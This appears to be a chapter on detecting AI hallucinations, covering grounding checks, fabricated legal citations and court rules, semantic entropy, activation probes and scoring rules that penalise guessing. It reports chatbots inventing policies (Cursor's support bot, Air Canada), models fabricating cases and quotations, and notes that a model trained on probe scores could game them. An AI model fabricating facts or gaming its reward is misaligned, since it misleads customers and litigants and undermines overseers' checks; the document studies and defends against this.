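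A language model may not have written the answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only later that month. The answer may have been an outdated script that an employee wrote. Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to a script and to a language model's fabrication.

In April 2025, some customers of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, found that the program logged them out when they switched between computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an emailed reply from "Sam", which Fortune reported was an AI-powered bot. According to the email, which eWeek quoted, Cursor was designed for "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such rule, but other customers took the email as confirmation of a new policy, and several announced that they were cancelling. According to dev.ua,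 a Cursor representative corrected the answer on Reddit three hours later, and the co-founder Michael Truell apologised.

A grounding check has to reject claims that no document supports, as well as claims that a document contradicts. A program that looked only for contradictions would have caught the Air Canada chatbot's error, because the airline had published a page that contradicted it. The same program would have missed Sam's error, because Cursor probably had no page that contradicted it, since companies seldom publish a list of the rules they don't have.

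### Checking the Air Canada answer

A grounding check usually starts by splitting the response into claims that can each be true or false on their own. Splitting at full stops is not enough, because a sentence can assume a claim without stating it. In the Air Canada answer, the harmful claim was that customers could apply after travelling. A long sentence asking them to send in a form assumed this while explaining how to do it. A language model can rewrite such a sentence as a list of separate claims, but if it leaves out the assumption, none of the later steps will test it.

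For each claim, the program then searches the documents for the passages closest in meaning. Here the search would have been short, because the answer linked to the right page. A model then reads the claim together with each passage and scores how well the passage supports it. Similar wording is not enough to show support. A search program might rate "you can apply after you travel" and "you cannot apply after you travel" as nearly identical, since they differ by only a few letters.

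Using the airline's policy as the tribunal recorded it, the check would produce something like this:

| Claim in the chatbot's answer | What the policy contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | The same statement | Supported |
| A customer who has already travelled can apply | The policy does not cover requests made after travel | Contradicted |
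| The customer has 90 days from the date of the ticket | No mention of this deadline | Unsupported |
| The customer applies with a ticket refund form | No mention of this form | Unsupported |

The tribunal quoted only part of the page, so the full text might say more about deadlines and forms. Those details would make little difference to the customer, because they matter only if a late application is possible.

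The program has to combine the scores into one decision. A simple rule is:

score of a claim = highest support from any retrieved passage

score of the answer = lowest score of any of its claims

Suppose the four claims score 0.95, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.20. The answer gets the lowest score, 0.03, and the program stops it. Averaging the scores would be risky in longer answers. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.03, the average is 0.86, which looks acceptable even though the one bad claim may cost the customer money.

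The program then passes, repairs or blocks the answer. It could repair this one by deleting the last three claims and adding that the airline doesn't accept requests after travel. With that information, Moffatt could have asked for the reduced fare before flying. A repaired answer needs a second check, because the model that rewrites it can make new mistakes. For Cursor, the documents would have contained nothing to replace the invented rule, so the program would have had to block the answer and pass the question to an employee.

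The lowest-score rule makes false alarms more common in long answers. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of well-supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will stop a correct answer with ten claims about 18% of the time:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

As with harmful text, if false claims are rare, most of the answers that such a checker stops will be correct. The 2% is an assumption, but it shows why an error rate that looks small for single claims can be a nuisance for a busy customer service department. An operator can reduce false alarms by accepting weaker support for claims, but the checker will then miss more fabrications.

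### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have long done much the same check by hand. Before filing a brief, someone is supposed to look up every case it cites and confirm that each one supports the argument. In 2023, two New York lawyers skipped this step. They represented Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a personal injury, and they used ChatGPT to research their response to Avianca's motion to dismiss.

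Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to his summary, the filing by Mata's lawyers cited at least six court decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, Mata's lawyers submitted apparent copies, which ChatGPT had also written. They had checked the model's text only against more of its own output.

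In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He accepted in the sanctions order that lawyers may use a reliable AI tool, but pointed out that existing rules gave them "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings.

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. In some of these decisions, the court gave a warning but no penalty. The database contained 1,455 cases in May. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells access to legal data.

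The true number of filings with invented material is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives several reasons: many inventions go unnoticed, judges don't mention all those they notice, and most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Counts also depend on what the compiler includes. The barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 British cases by the end of October 2026 (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026), but he includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. Charlotin's database had listed 59 from Britain in June.

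It is harder to tell whether the problem is shrinking. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reported that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin attributes a fall in 2026 to greater awareness and better models. But Vaquill counted 207 American cases involving lawyers in all of 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The worldwide fall and Vaquill's counts can both be right if the number of cases peaked early in 2026.

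### Who failed to check

People who represent themselves account for 885 of the 1,492 American cases and lawyers for 587. People without a lawyer may not know that a cited case can be looked up, or where, but lawyers do, and their cases show several ways a check can fail after someone has started it.

In Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

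Two partners at a Maryland firm found real cases for their briefs in the legal database Westlaw. According to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026), they told the judge that a closed AI system had introduced errors into the quotations while editing the briefs. A check before the editing would have missed these errors. The firm has since stopped using the tool to edit documents that contain citations.

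In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a report in the Guardian, which understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". If the Guardian is right, trusting an AI search summary may have been enough to lead a prosecutor to cite a nonexistent case in court.

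### Cases that exist but don't support the point

An existence check looks up a citation in an index and reports whether there is a match. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a tool called Citation Lookup, which takes the reader to the cited case. A version for software developers can check all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million in the organisation's database. Such a program should have found no match for the six invented cases in *Mata*. The check takes little computation because it doesn't require analysing the legal argument.

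For the same reason, Free Law Project's tool can't tell whether a case supports the point it is cited for, so someone still has to read the case. Hicks (2026) acknowledges this limit in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for Free Law Project.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in November 2026, depended on this difference. A partner at a law firm had signed a brief with fabricated quotations, and he filed a corrected version after the other side objected. According to Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026), the correction removed the quotation marks around the invented words but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. When the other side objected again, the plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the cases were real and supported their arguments. An existence check would have confirmed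 that the cases were real, but not that they supported the arguments. The court sanctioned the partner personally but not his firm, because the firm had a clear policy on using AI. An Oregon court similarly called it a coverup when lawyers deleted invented cases but left the legal statements that rested on them.

People make the same kind of mistake without AI. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B) in its notice that it would not adopt a special rule on AI. That rule exists, but it deals with certain bankruptcy appeals. The court meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), on the discipline of lawyers, and later corrected the notice. *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (The National Law Review, 2026) points out that reading the cited rule would have revealed the error.

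A grounding check on the text of the cited case can find more than an existence check, though some mistakes escape both:

| Mistake | Existence check | Grounding check against the cited case |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Finds it | Finds it, since there is no text to compare |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Misses it | Finds it |
| Real case cited for a point it doesn't make | Misses it | Can find it |
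| Real case that a later court overturned | Misses it | Misses it unless the documents include the later ruling |
| Argument that gives away too much | Misses it | Misses it |

Lawyers use a database called a citator to find out whether later courts have overturned a case, and Free Law Project is building a free one. Detecting the last mistake in the table takes a lawyer who knows what the client wants, because no lookup can do it. Hicks cites tests that Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

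### What courts now require

From 1 January 2027, anyone who signs a filing in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, certifies that a person has checked it. According to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026), that person must independently verify that the cited authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, that each authority supports the point it is cited for, and that the filing complies with the relevant rules and ethical duties. The court therefore requires both an existence check and a grounding check. If the filer doesn't comply, the court may disregard the argument, strike out the document or decide the appeal against the filer.

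The first draft of the rule covered only documents prepared with generative AI. The final version covers every filing, so judges need not establish which tool wrote a false sentence. That would often be difficult, since the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted.

Some other courts ask for less. The Supreme Court of Texas has given preliminary approval to a rule under which signing a filing certifies that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, but not that the cases support the argument. A Florida rule requires that authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Connecticut's judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according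 to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In a federal case described by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court asked for a table of every citation, showing where the filer had found it and confirming that it existed and supported the point.

The Fifth Circuit declined to adopt a certification rule in 2024 because it considered existing duties sufficient. A later ruling supports that view. In *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in Brooklyn, Judge Margo Brodie held in October 2026 that Rule 11, which governs the signing of court papers, already requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on. The defendant's lawyer had admitted to not confirming cases that an AI tool found before citing them. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) notes that the judge found a violation but imposed no sanction, since Rule 11 leaves sanctions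 to the court's discretion.

The argument for a new rule is that a busy lawyer, or a person with no lawyer, can put "Verify that each authority supports its proposition" on a checklist. The National Law Review supports the Tenth Circuit's rule for this reason but concedes that its effect is unproven. The lawyers in *Mata* already had a duty to check, and a signature does not show that the signer read anything.

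### How well automatic checks perform

Many legal research tools retrieve documents before they write an answer (retrieval-augmented generation). The answer is then more likely to be based on real cases, but the model can still misread them or add claims they don't support. A tool may retrieve documents without running a grounding check on the finished answer.

The best-known measurement of such research tools is a 2025 Stanford study by Varun Magesh and colleagues. UNC Law Library reports that the study found a hallucination rate of 17 to 33%. The Daily Record, citing Stanford research, reports a rate of about 17% for specialised tools and up to 88% for general AI tools on specific legal questions. These figures are now dated because both the models and the products have changed. They also measure how often the writing tools made mistakes, not how many of those mistakes a separate checker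 would have caught.

Later evidence shows that the problem persists, but not how common it is. In April 2026, a lawyer in the Sixth Circuit admitted using CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw. The court warned that risks remain "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Vaquill found about 30 to 40 American entries that involved lawyers and named a product sold to the legal profession. An error rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody knows how many lawyers used the same products without errors or with errors that no one noticed.

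Charlotin compared legal technology companies' marketing claims about hallucinations over time and found that most companies overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). He has his own automatic reference checker, PelAIkan, so he has a stake in the subject, but anyone can compare the old advertisements with the new ones. Buyers need to know what a claim covers. A company that promises a real decision behind every citation is promising only that the decision exists. A claim of 99% accuracy means little unless the company also states how many of the test statements were false. If one in a hundred was false, a checker that approved everything would be 99% accurate.

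#### Small checkers for one task

A large language model can do the scoring in a grounding check, but running it on every claim is slow and expensive. Companies may therefore prefer a small model trained for one job. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes a way to train such models at the bank JPMorgan Chase. The paper lists hallucination among the problems that need specialised checks, but its experiments cover only two checks on what users type. These detect questions outside a chatbot's subject and prompt injection, which is text meant to make a model depart from its instructions.

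A new application has plenty of ordinary questions in its records but few examples of misuse, so Fence uses a language model to write artificial ones. A second model receives an artificial example alongside a real question, guesses which is which and gives its reasons. A third program uses those reasons to rewrite the first model's instructions to make the next examples more realistic. The researchers then train a small model on the real and artificial questions together. For the off-topic check, they used 250 of each.

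They tested the trained models on real questions that people had labelled. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is a calculation of what a program would score if it labelled every question safe:

| Checker | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Prompt injection: macro F1 | Prompt injection: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, trained with Fence | 66 | 76% | 92 | 95% |
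| GPT-5.2, with written instructions | 45 | 72% | 73 | 78% |
| Gemma-3-1B, untrained | 44 | 77% | 45 | 80% |
| Every question labelled safe | 44 | 77% | 45 | 80% |

The untrained Gemma model, which has only a billion parameters, scored the same as it would have by approving everything. Training made it useful against prompt injection, where it also beat the much larger GPT-5.2. The result for off-topic questions is weaker, with accuracy one point lower than approving everything would have achieved, although the higher F1 shows that the model caught some of the 46 off-topic questions among the 200 in the test. The improvement over GPT-5.2 may also depend on GPT-5.2's instructions, which another language model wrote.

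Lakara and colleagues have shown that a small model can learn a narrow task from a few hundred examples. It is unclear whether the same method would work for grounding, because a grounding check has to read a different document each time, while an off-topic check can learn its subject during training. If Air Canada changed its bereavement policy, the checker would need to follow the new page immediately, without retraining.

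### When the documents are wrong or missing

A grounding check measures agreement with documents, and documents contain errors. In the Air Canada decision, Rivers wrote that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for the two flights, but the prices he lists, $794.98 and $845.38, add up to $1,640.36. He also wrote that the first flight would have cost $474.23 at the bereavement rate, but the fare, charges and tax he gives for it add up to $464.23. With both sums corrected, the damages would have been $670.88 instead of $650.88. A grounding check would pass a chatbot's answer that Moffatt paid $1,630.36, because that figure appears in the official decision.

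An outdated page causes the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose Air Canada's website still had an old help page that allowed applications within 90 days. The program might have retrieved both the old page and the current one, and the old page would have been enough to approve the answer under the rule that uses the highest support from any passage. The program could instead block every answer that any passage contradicts, but then one forgotten page could block correct answers too. Someone at the company has to remove old pages or mark which page takes precedence.

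When Free Law Project's lookup finds no match for a citation, the citation may be invented, mistyped or missing from the database. Most American cases are in state courts, and Free Law Project has many of those courts' opinions but doesn't yet have their dockets and filings. A person has to look further before accusing anyone of making up the citation.

Even with a complete collection of documents, two competent lawyers can read the same decision and disagree about whether it covers a new situation. The National Law Review asks the Tenth Circuit to explain that its rule requires a defensible reading of a case, since a lawyer may check properly and still lose the argument. An automatic checker that returns a single score hides such disagreement.

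Some true statements have no supporting document. The Cursor representative correctly wrote on Reddit that customers could use the program on several machines. But if no page in the company's help centre mentioned the subject, a strict grounding check would have stopped that answer as well as Sam's. An operator can let unsupported statements through with a warning, send them to an employee, or look for signs of invention in the model itself, which requires no documents.

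## Detecting fabricated names and facts from the model's own signals

When Cursor's support bot made up a rule about devices, the company probably had no document that contradicted it. But if someone had asked the bot the same question ten times, it might have given several different rules. The model's internal activations might also have differed from those behind a well-documented fact. Researchers have built checks on both signals, but these checks only estimate how likely it is that a detail is invented and can't supply the correct one.

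### Asking the same question ten times

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) look for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant of the protein and sometimes a different one.

Language models choose each token partly at random, so a program can collect ten answers by sending one question ten times. A second language model compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The program then computes the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings:

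H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. A more elaborate version weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but it performs about equally well.

Suppose a program sends the parent's question about cough syrup ten times. With natural logarithms, two possible results look like this:

| Ten answers | Calculation | H |
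|---|---|---|
| Seven say 5 ml, two say 10 ml, one says 15 ml | 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 | 0.80 |
| All ten say 15 ml | 1 × 0 | 0 |

Ten different doses would give the highest possible value, 2.30. An operator who sends every question that scores above 0.5 to a pharmacist would catch the first case. The score doesn't show which dose is right, though, and the majority answer of 5 ml may well be correct.

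The second case passes with a perfect score even if 15 ml is a dangerous dose. If the model's training data contained the wrong number often enough, the model may repeat it every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't address such consistent errors. A grounding check against the leaflet would catch this error.

The grouping step can also go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a British television service, some answers contained the full date and others only the year. The program counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

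Farquhar and colleagues measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), here the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy calculated from the exact wording averaged 0.691. A simple probe that read the model's final hidden state (its activations at one layer for one token) averaged 0.687, and it did worse on questions from a dataset it had not seen in training.

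Long answers take more work to check. The researchers tested 21 biographies written by GPT-4 by splitting them into 150 claims and having a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. This is practical for checking a finished biography, but the extra calls would delay replies in a live chat.

### Labels from a web search

A probe doesn't need repeated sampling because it reads activations that the model computes anyway. To train the probe to recognize which activations go with invented details, someone has to find many examples of such details and mark exactly where they occur.

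In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model's own signals to detect fabricated entities, such as the names of people and organisations, dates, and citations. An entity has a clear first and last token, so a program can judge it as soon as it appears, whereas a whole claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

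The researchers started with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts cover specialised topics, famous people, research that calls for references, and landmark court cases. They also added an instruction to provide as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, in order to draw out fabricated details.

Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the responses and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as fabricated, so a true but obscure detail could count as fabricated if the search didn't find it. Claude occasionally labelled phrases that weren't in the response, so a program discarded any that didn't match the original text word for word.

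The remaining labels still contained many errors. A person who independently searched for 50 of the entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a larger test, the researchers inserted 904 false details into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 (80.6%) but also labeled 15.8% of the unchanged entities as fabricated. Details that a model fabricates on its own may be harder to check, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

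These labels were used to train and test the probes. Some of a probe's apparent mistakes are therefore probably mistakes in the labels, and a probe may also be marked correct for repeating Claude's errors.

### A score for every token

As a model writes, it produces a hidden state for each token at each of its layers. Obeso and colleagues attached their probe about 95% of the way through the layers. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

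p = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is the function that maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The calculation takes very little compute. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested similar probes, which took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, while the model took 4.3 seconds to write its answer.

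An entity usually has several tokens, and its score is the highest of their scores. In "born in 2002", the model might write the year as two tokens, "20" and "02", and get only the second wrong. If the phrase's four tokens scored 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.85, the average would be 0.26, which is too low to suggest an error, but the highest score, 0.85, would flag the invented year.

Training gradually moves towards the same rule. At first, the probe learns to score every token in a fabricated entity high, which provides plenty of examples to learn from. Later, only one token in each fabricated entity has to score high, while every token in a genuine entity still has to score low. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens because entities are rare, and the probe could otherwise do well by ignoring them.

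A second version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the language model. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty for moving the model's word probabilities away from the original ones. With a suitable penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its score on a general knowledge test, and the probe still reached an AUC of 0.89.

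### Probes against semantic entropy

Obeso and colleagues concentrated on two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. These are the results for the larger one. The last column shows the recall of the LoRA probe when the false positive rate is 10%:

| Test | Semantic entropy, AUC | Linear probe, AUC | LoRA probe, AUC | LoRA probe, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
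| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The HealthBench result is the most encouraging because the probes did as well there as on LongFact, without training on any of HealthBench's medical conversations. Results on LongFact were similar for three smaller models from Google, Alibaba and Mistral, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 for LoRA probes trained on only 2,000 examples per model. Asking a Llama model whether a sentence in its own long answer contained a fabrication worked badly, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.68.

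Semantic entropy might have done better under other conditions. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues had the model continue the text ten times from just before each entity. Farquhar and colleagues had warned that resampled text can change subject, which makes the model look uncertain when it isn't, so they wrote separate questions for each claim. The TriviaQA test also left out every question that the model answered correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, which are the cases Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for.

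Semantic entropy outperformed a probe in the 2024 experiments, so the two studies seem to disagree. The amount of training data may explain much of the difference. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 training examples per dataset, whereas the probes for the two Llama models learned from about 25,000 labelled responses, most of them long. The kind of data also matters, since probes trained only on short trivia answers trailed by about 0.10 in AUC on long ones.

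Even with an AUC of 0.90, the probe can raise mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. If 50 of every 1,000 names and dates are invented, a probe with 72% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 36 of them but also flags 95 genuine ones, so only about 27% of its flags are correct. If false alarms were independent, an answer with twenty genuine entities would contain at least one false flag 88% of the time.

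Entity probes also have trouble with false connections between real things. Obeso and colleagues give the example of a scientist "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are both real, but the election may never have happened. Claude often labelled the whole phrase in such cases, which taught the probes to catch some of these errors. Cursor's invented rule contained no name, date or citation, so it is unclear whether an entity probe would have flagged it.

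### Declining to answer on a high score

A product could highlight a doubtful name, look it up, or stop the answer. Obeso and colleagues tried stopping. They gave their five models questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and replaced the answer with an admission of ignorance as soon as any token scored above 0.5. The table converts their results into right and wrong answers per 100 questions:

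| Model | Right, no probe | Wrong, no probe | Right, with probe | Wrong, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21 | 55 | 10 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 5 | 24 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 5 | 54 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 4 | 75 | 1 | 10 |

For the largest model, the probe removed 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones. About half of the remaining answers were correct, up from 28%. Losing so many right answers would make the probe a poor fit for a general chatbot, and the researchers concede that users who expect accurate and helpful answers would not accept it. It could make more sense for medicine doses, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing one, but even there an operator would hardly want a system whose answers are wrong half the time.

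### Newer probes

*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) replaced the weighted sum with a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can detect more complicated patterns. The paper used the labelled LongFact data and Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The probe raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 on LongFact and from 0.83 to 0.92 on TriviaQA. On HealthBench its AUC was 0.955, slightly below a linear probe's 0.965.

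The details inspire less confidence. On an enlarged version of LongFact, the new probe had a higher AUC than the linear probe, but at the threshold the researchers used, it found only 8% of the fabricated tokens, while the linear probe found 58%. In all eight rows that report both accuracy and AUC, the two figures are identical, which would almost never happen with two different measures. Liang and Wang claim that precision on TriviaQA improved by more than 270%, but their own figures show a rise from 0.118 to 0.389, which is 230%. They also scored single tokens instead of entities, so their 0.95 isn't directly comparable with the 0.90 in the earlier study.

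A business that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations. It could instead pass the finished text through a model it runs itself and attach a probe to that model. Obeso and colleagues tested this with their five models, and the AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked text from the model it was trained on. Probes on larger models worked better, but text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because it contained true details that the smaller model had never learned.

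*External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) extends this idea with token-level probes on three small models. Part of its data comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents. An answer can contradict its document without containing an invented name, which is a different kind of error from those in LongFact. *OpenHalDet* (2026) is a benchmark that stores the hidden states along with each response. Researchers can therefore run both probes and text-only methods on the same answers, which would help settle disputes like the one over semantic entropy.

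#### Training a model on probe scores

Instead of stopping a bad answer, developers can use probes to teach a model to correct itself. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They used Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each claim is fabricated.
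2. If the probability is high, Gemma receives the claim in a separate conversation and has to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Further probes score the withdrawal or correction. These probes learned from the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web.
4. Training rewards Gemma for high scores, as long as the text is also readable and on topic.

Scoring with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as asking Gemini. The finished system produced 58% fewer fabrications than the original Gemma. Of those 58 points, only 10 came from Gemma fabricating less in the first place, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing the answer, which reduced fabrications in the rest of it.

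The 58% reduction also depends on generating 32 corrections for each doubtful claim and using the probes to pick the best. When no corrections were inserted during the writing, the reduction was 31%. The original Gemma, with no extra training, achieved about the same 31% when it had the monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. Much of the benefit therefore comes from interrupting the model at the right moment.

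A model trained against a probe may learn to produce activations that score well while its statements stay false, which would make the probe useless as a check. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could not alter the activations directly. The trained model could still learn wordings that get undeservedly high scores from the probes.

### Why models guess, and a scoring rule against it

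In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that developers reward the behaviour these detectors try to catch. Three of the four authors were at OpenAI. As an example of this behaviour, they asked an open DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" traces some fabrication to the early stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one that its training data never mentioned. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that the rate of fabrication after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should invent at least about 20% of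 the birthdays it gives. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear often in the data.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

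Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the rule in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen threshold. If the model has probability p of being right, the average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the best strategy is to answer when confidence exceeds the threshold. With t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

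| Confidence | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |
| 80% | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 60% | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Say "I don't know" |

The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3. The later version in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure.

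The Nature version also tests the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed, a crude method related to semantic entropy. Under ordinary grading, this method reduced errors but also lowered the score, so a developer who wanted a high score would not use it. When the questions included the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the models picked the better of their two answers instead.

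The same experiment shows a weakness in the remedy. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers given were wrong, even though the question had stated the penalty. The rule only works if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. A false belief that the model repeats with complete confidence passes any threshold, and it also gets a semantic entropy of zero.

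Changing the tests would also leave other incentives in place. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences, in which people compare answers and often choose a fluent, confident one over a hedged one. So a model could learn to sound certain even if every public test penalised errors. A company that wants fewer fabrications can penalise them in its own training without waiting for public tests to change.

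Another difficulty is choosing t. At 0.75, a model has to withhold an answer with a 70% chance of being right. Someone trying to remember the name of a film might want that answer, but a parent measuring out medicine should not rely on it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that how much harm an error does depends on the situation, which is why they want each question to state its threshold. Ordinary users don't state one, so a product's developers would still have to choose it for them. The rule is also hard to apply to long answers. If a biography has nineteen correct dates and one wrong one, withholding all of it would also withhold the nineteen correct dates.

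### How often recent models fabricate

Published rates range from under 1% to over 90%, partly because models differ and partly because the tests measure different things:

| Test | What counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up microbes | Classifying a species that doesn't exist | GPT-5-nano 0.5%, GPT-5 2.5%, Grok 4 4%, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) 92% |
| Radiotherapy incidents | Made-up or inaccurate information in an analysis | Gemini 2.5 Pro 11%, Grok 3 29%, GPT-4o 32%, o3 61% |
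| SimpleQA | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Llama 3.3 (70 billion) 55%, o4-mini over 75% |

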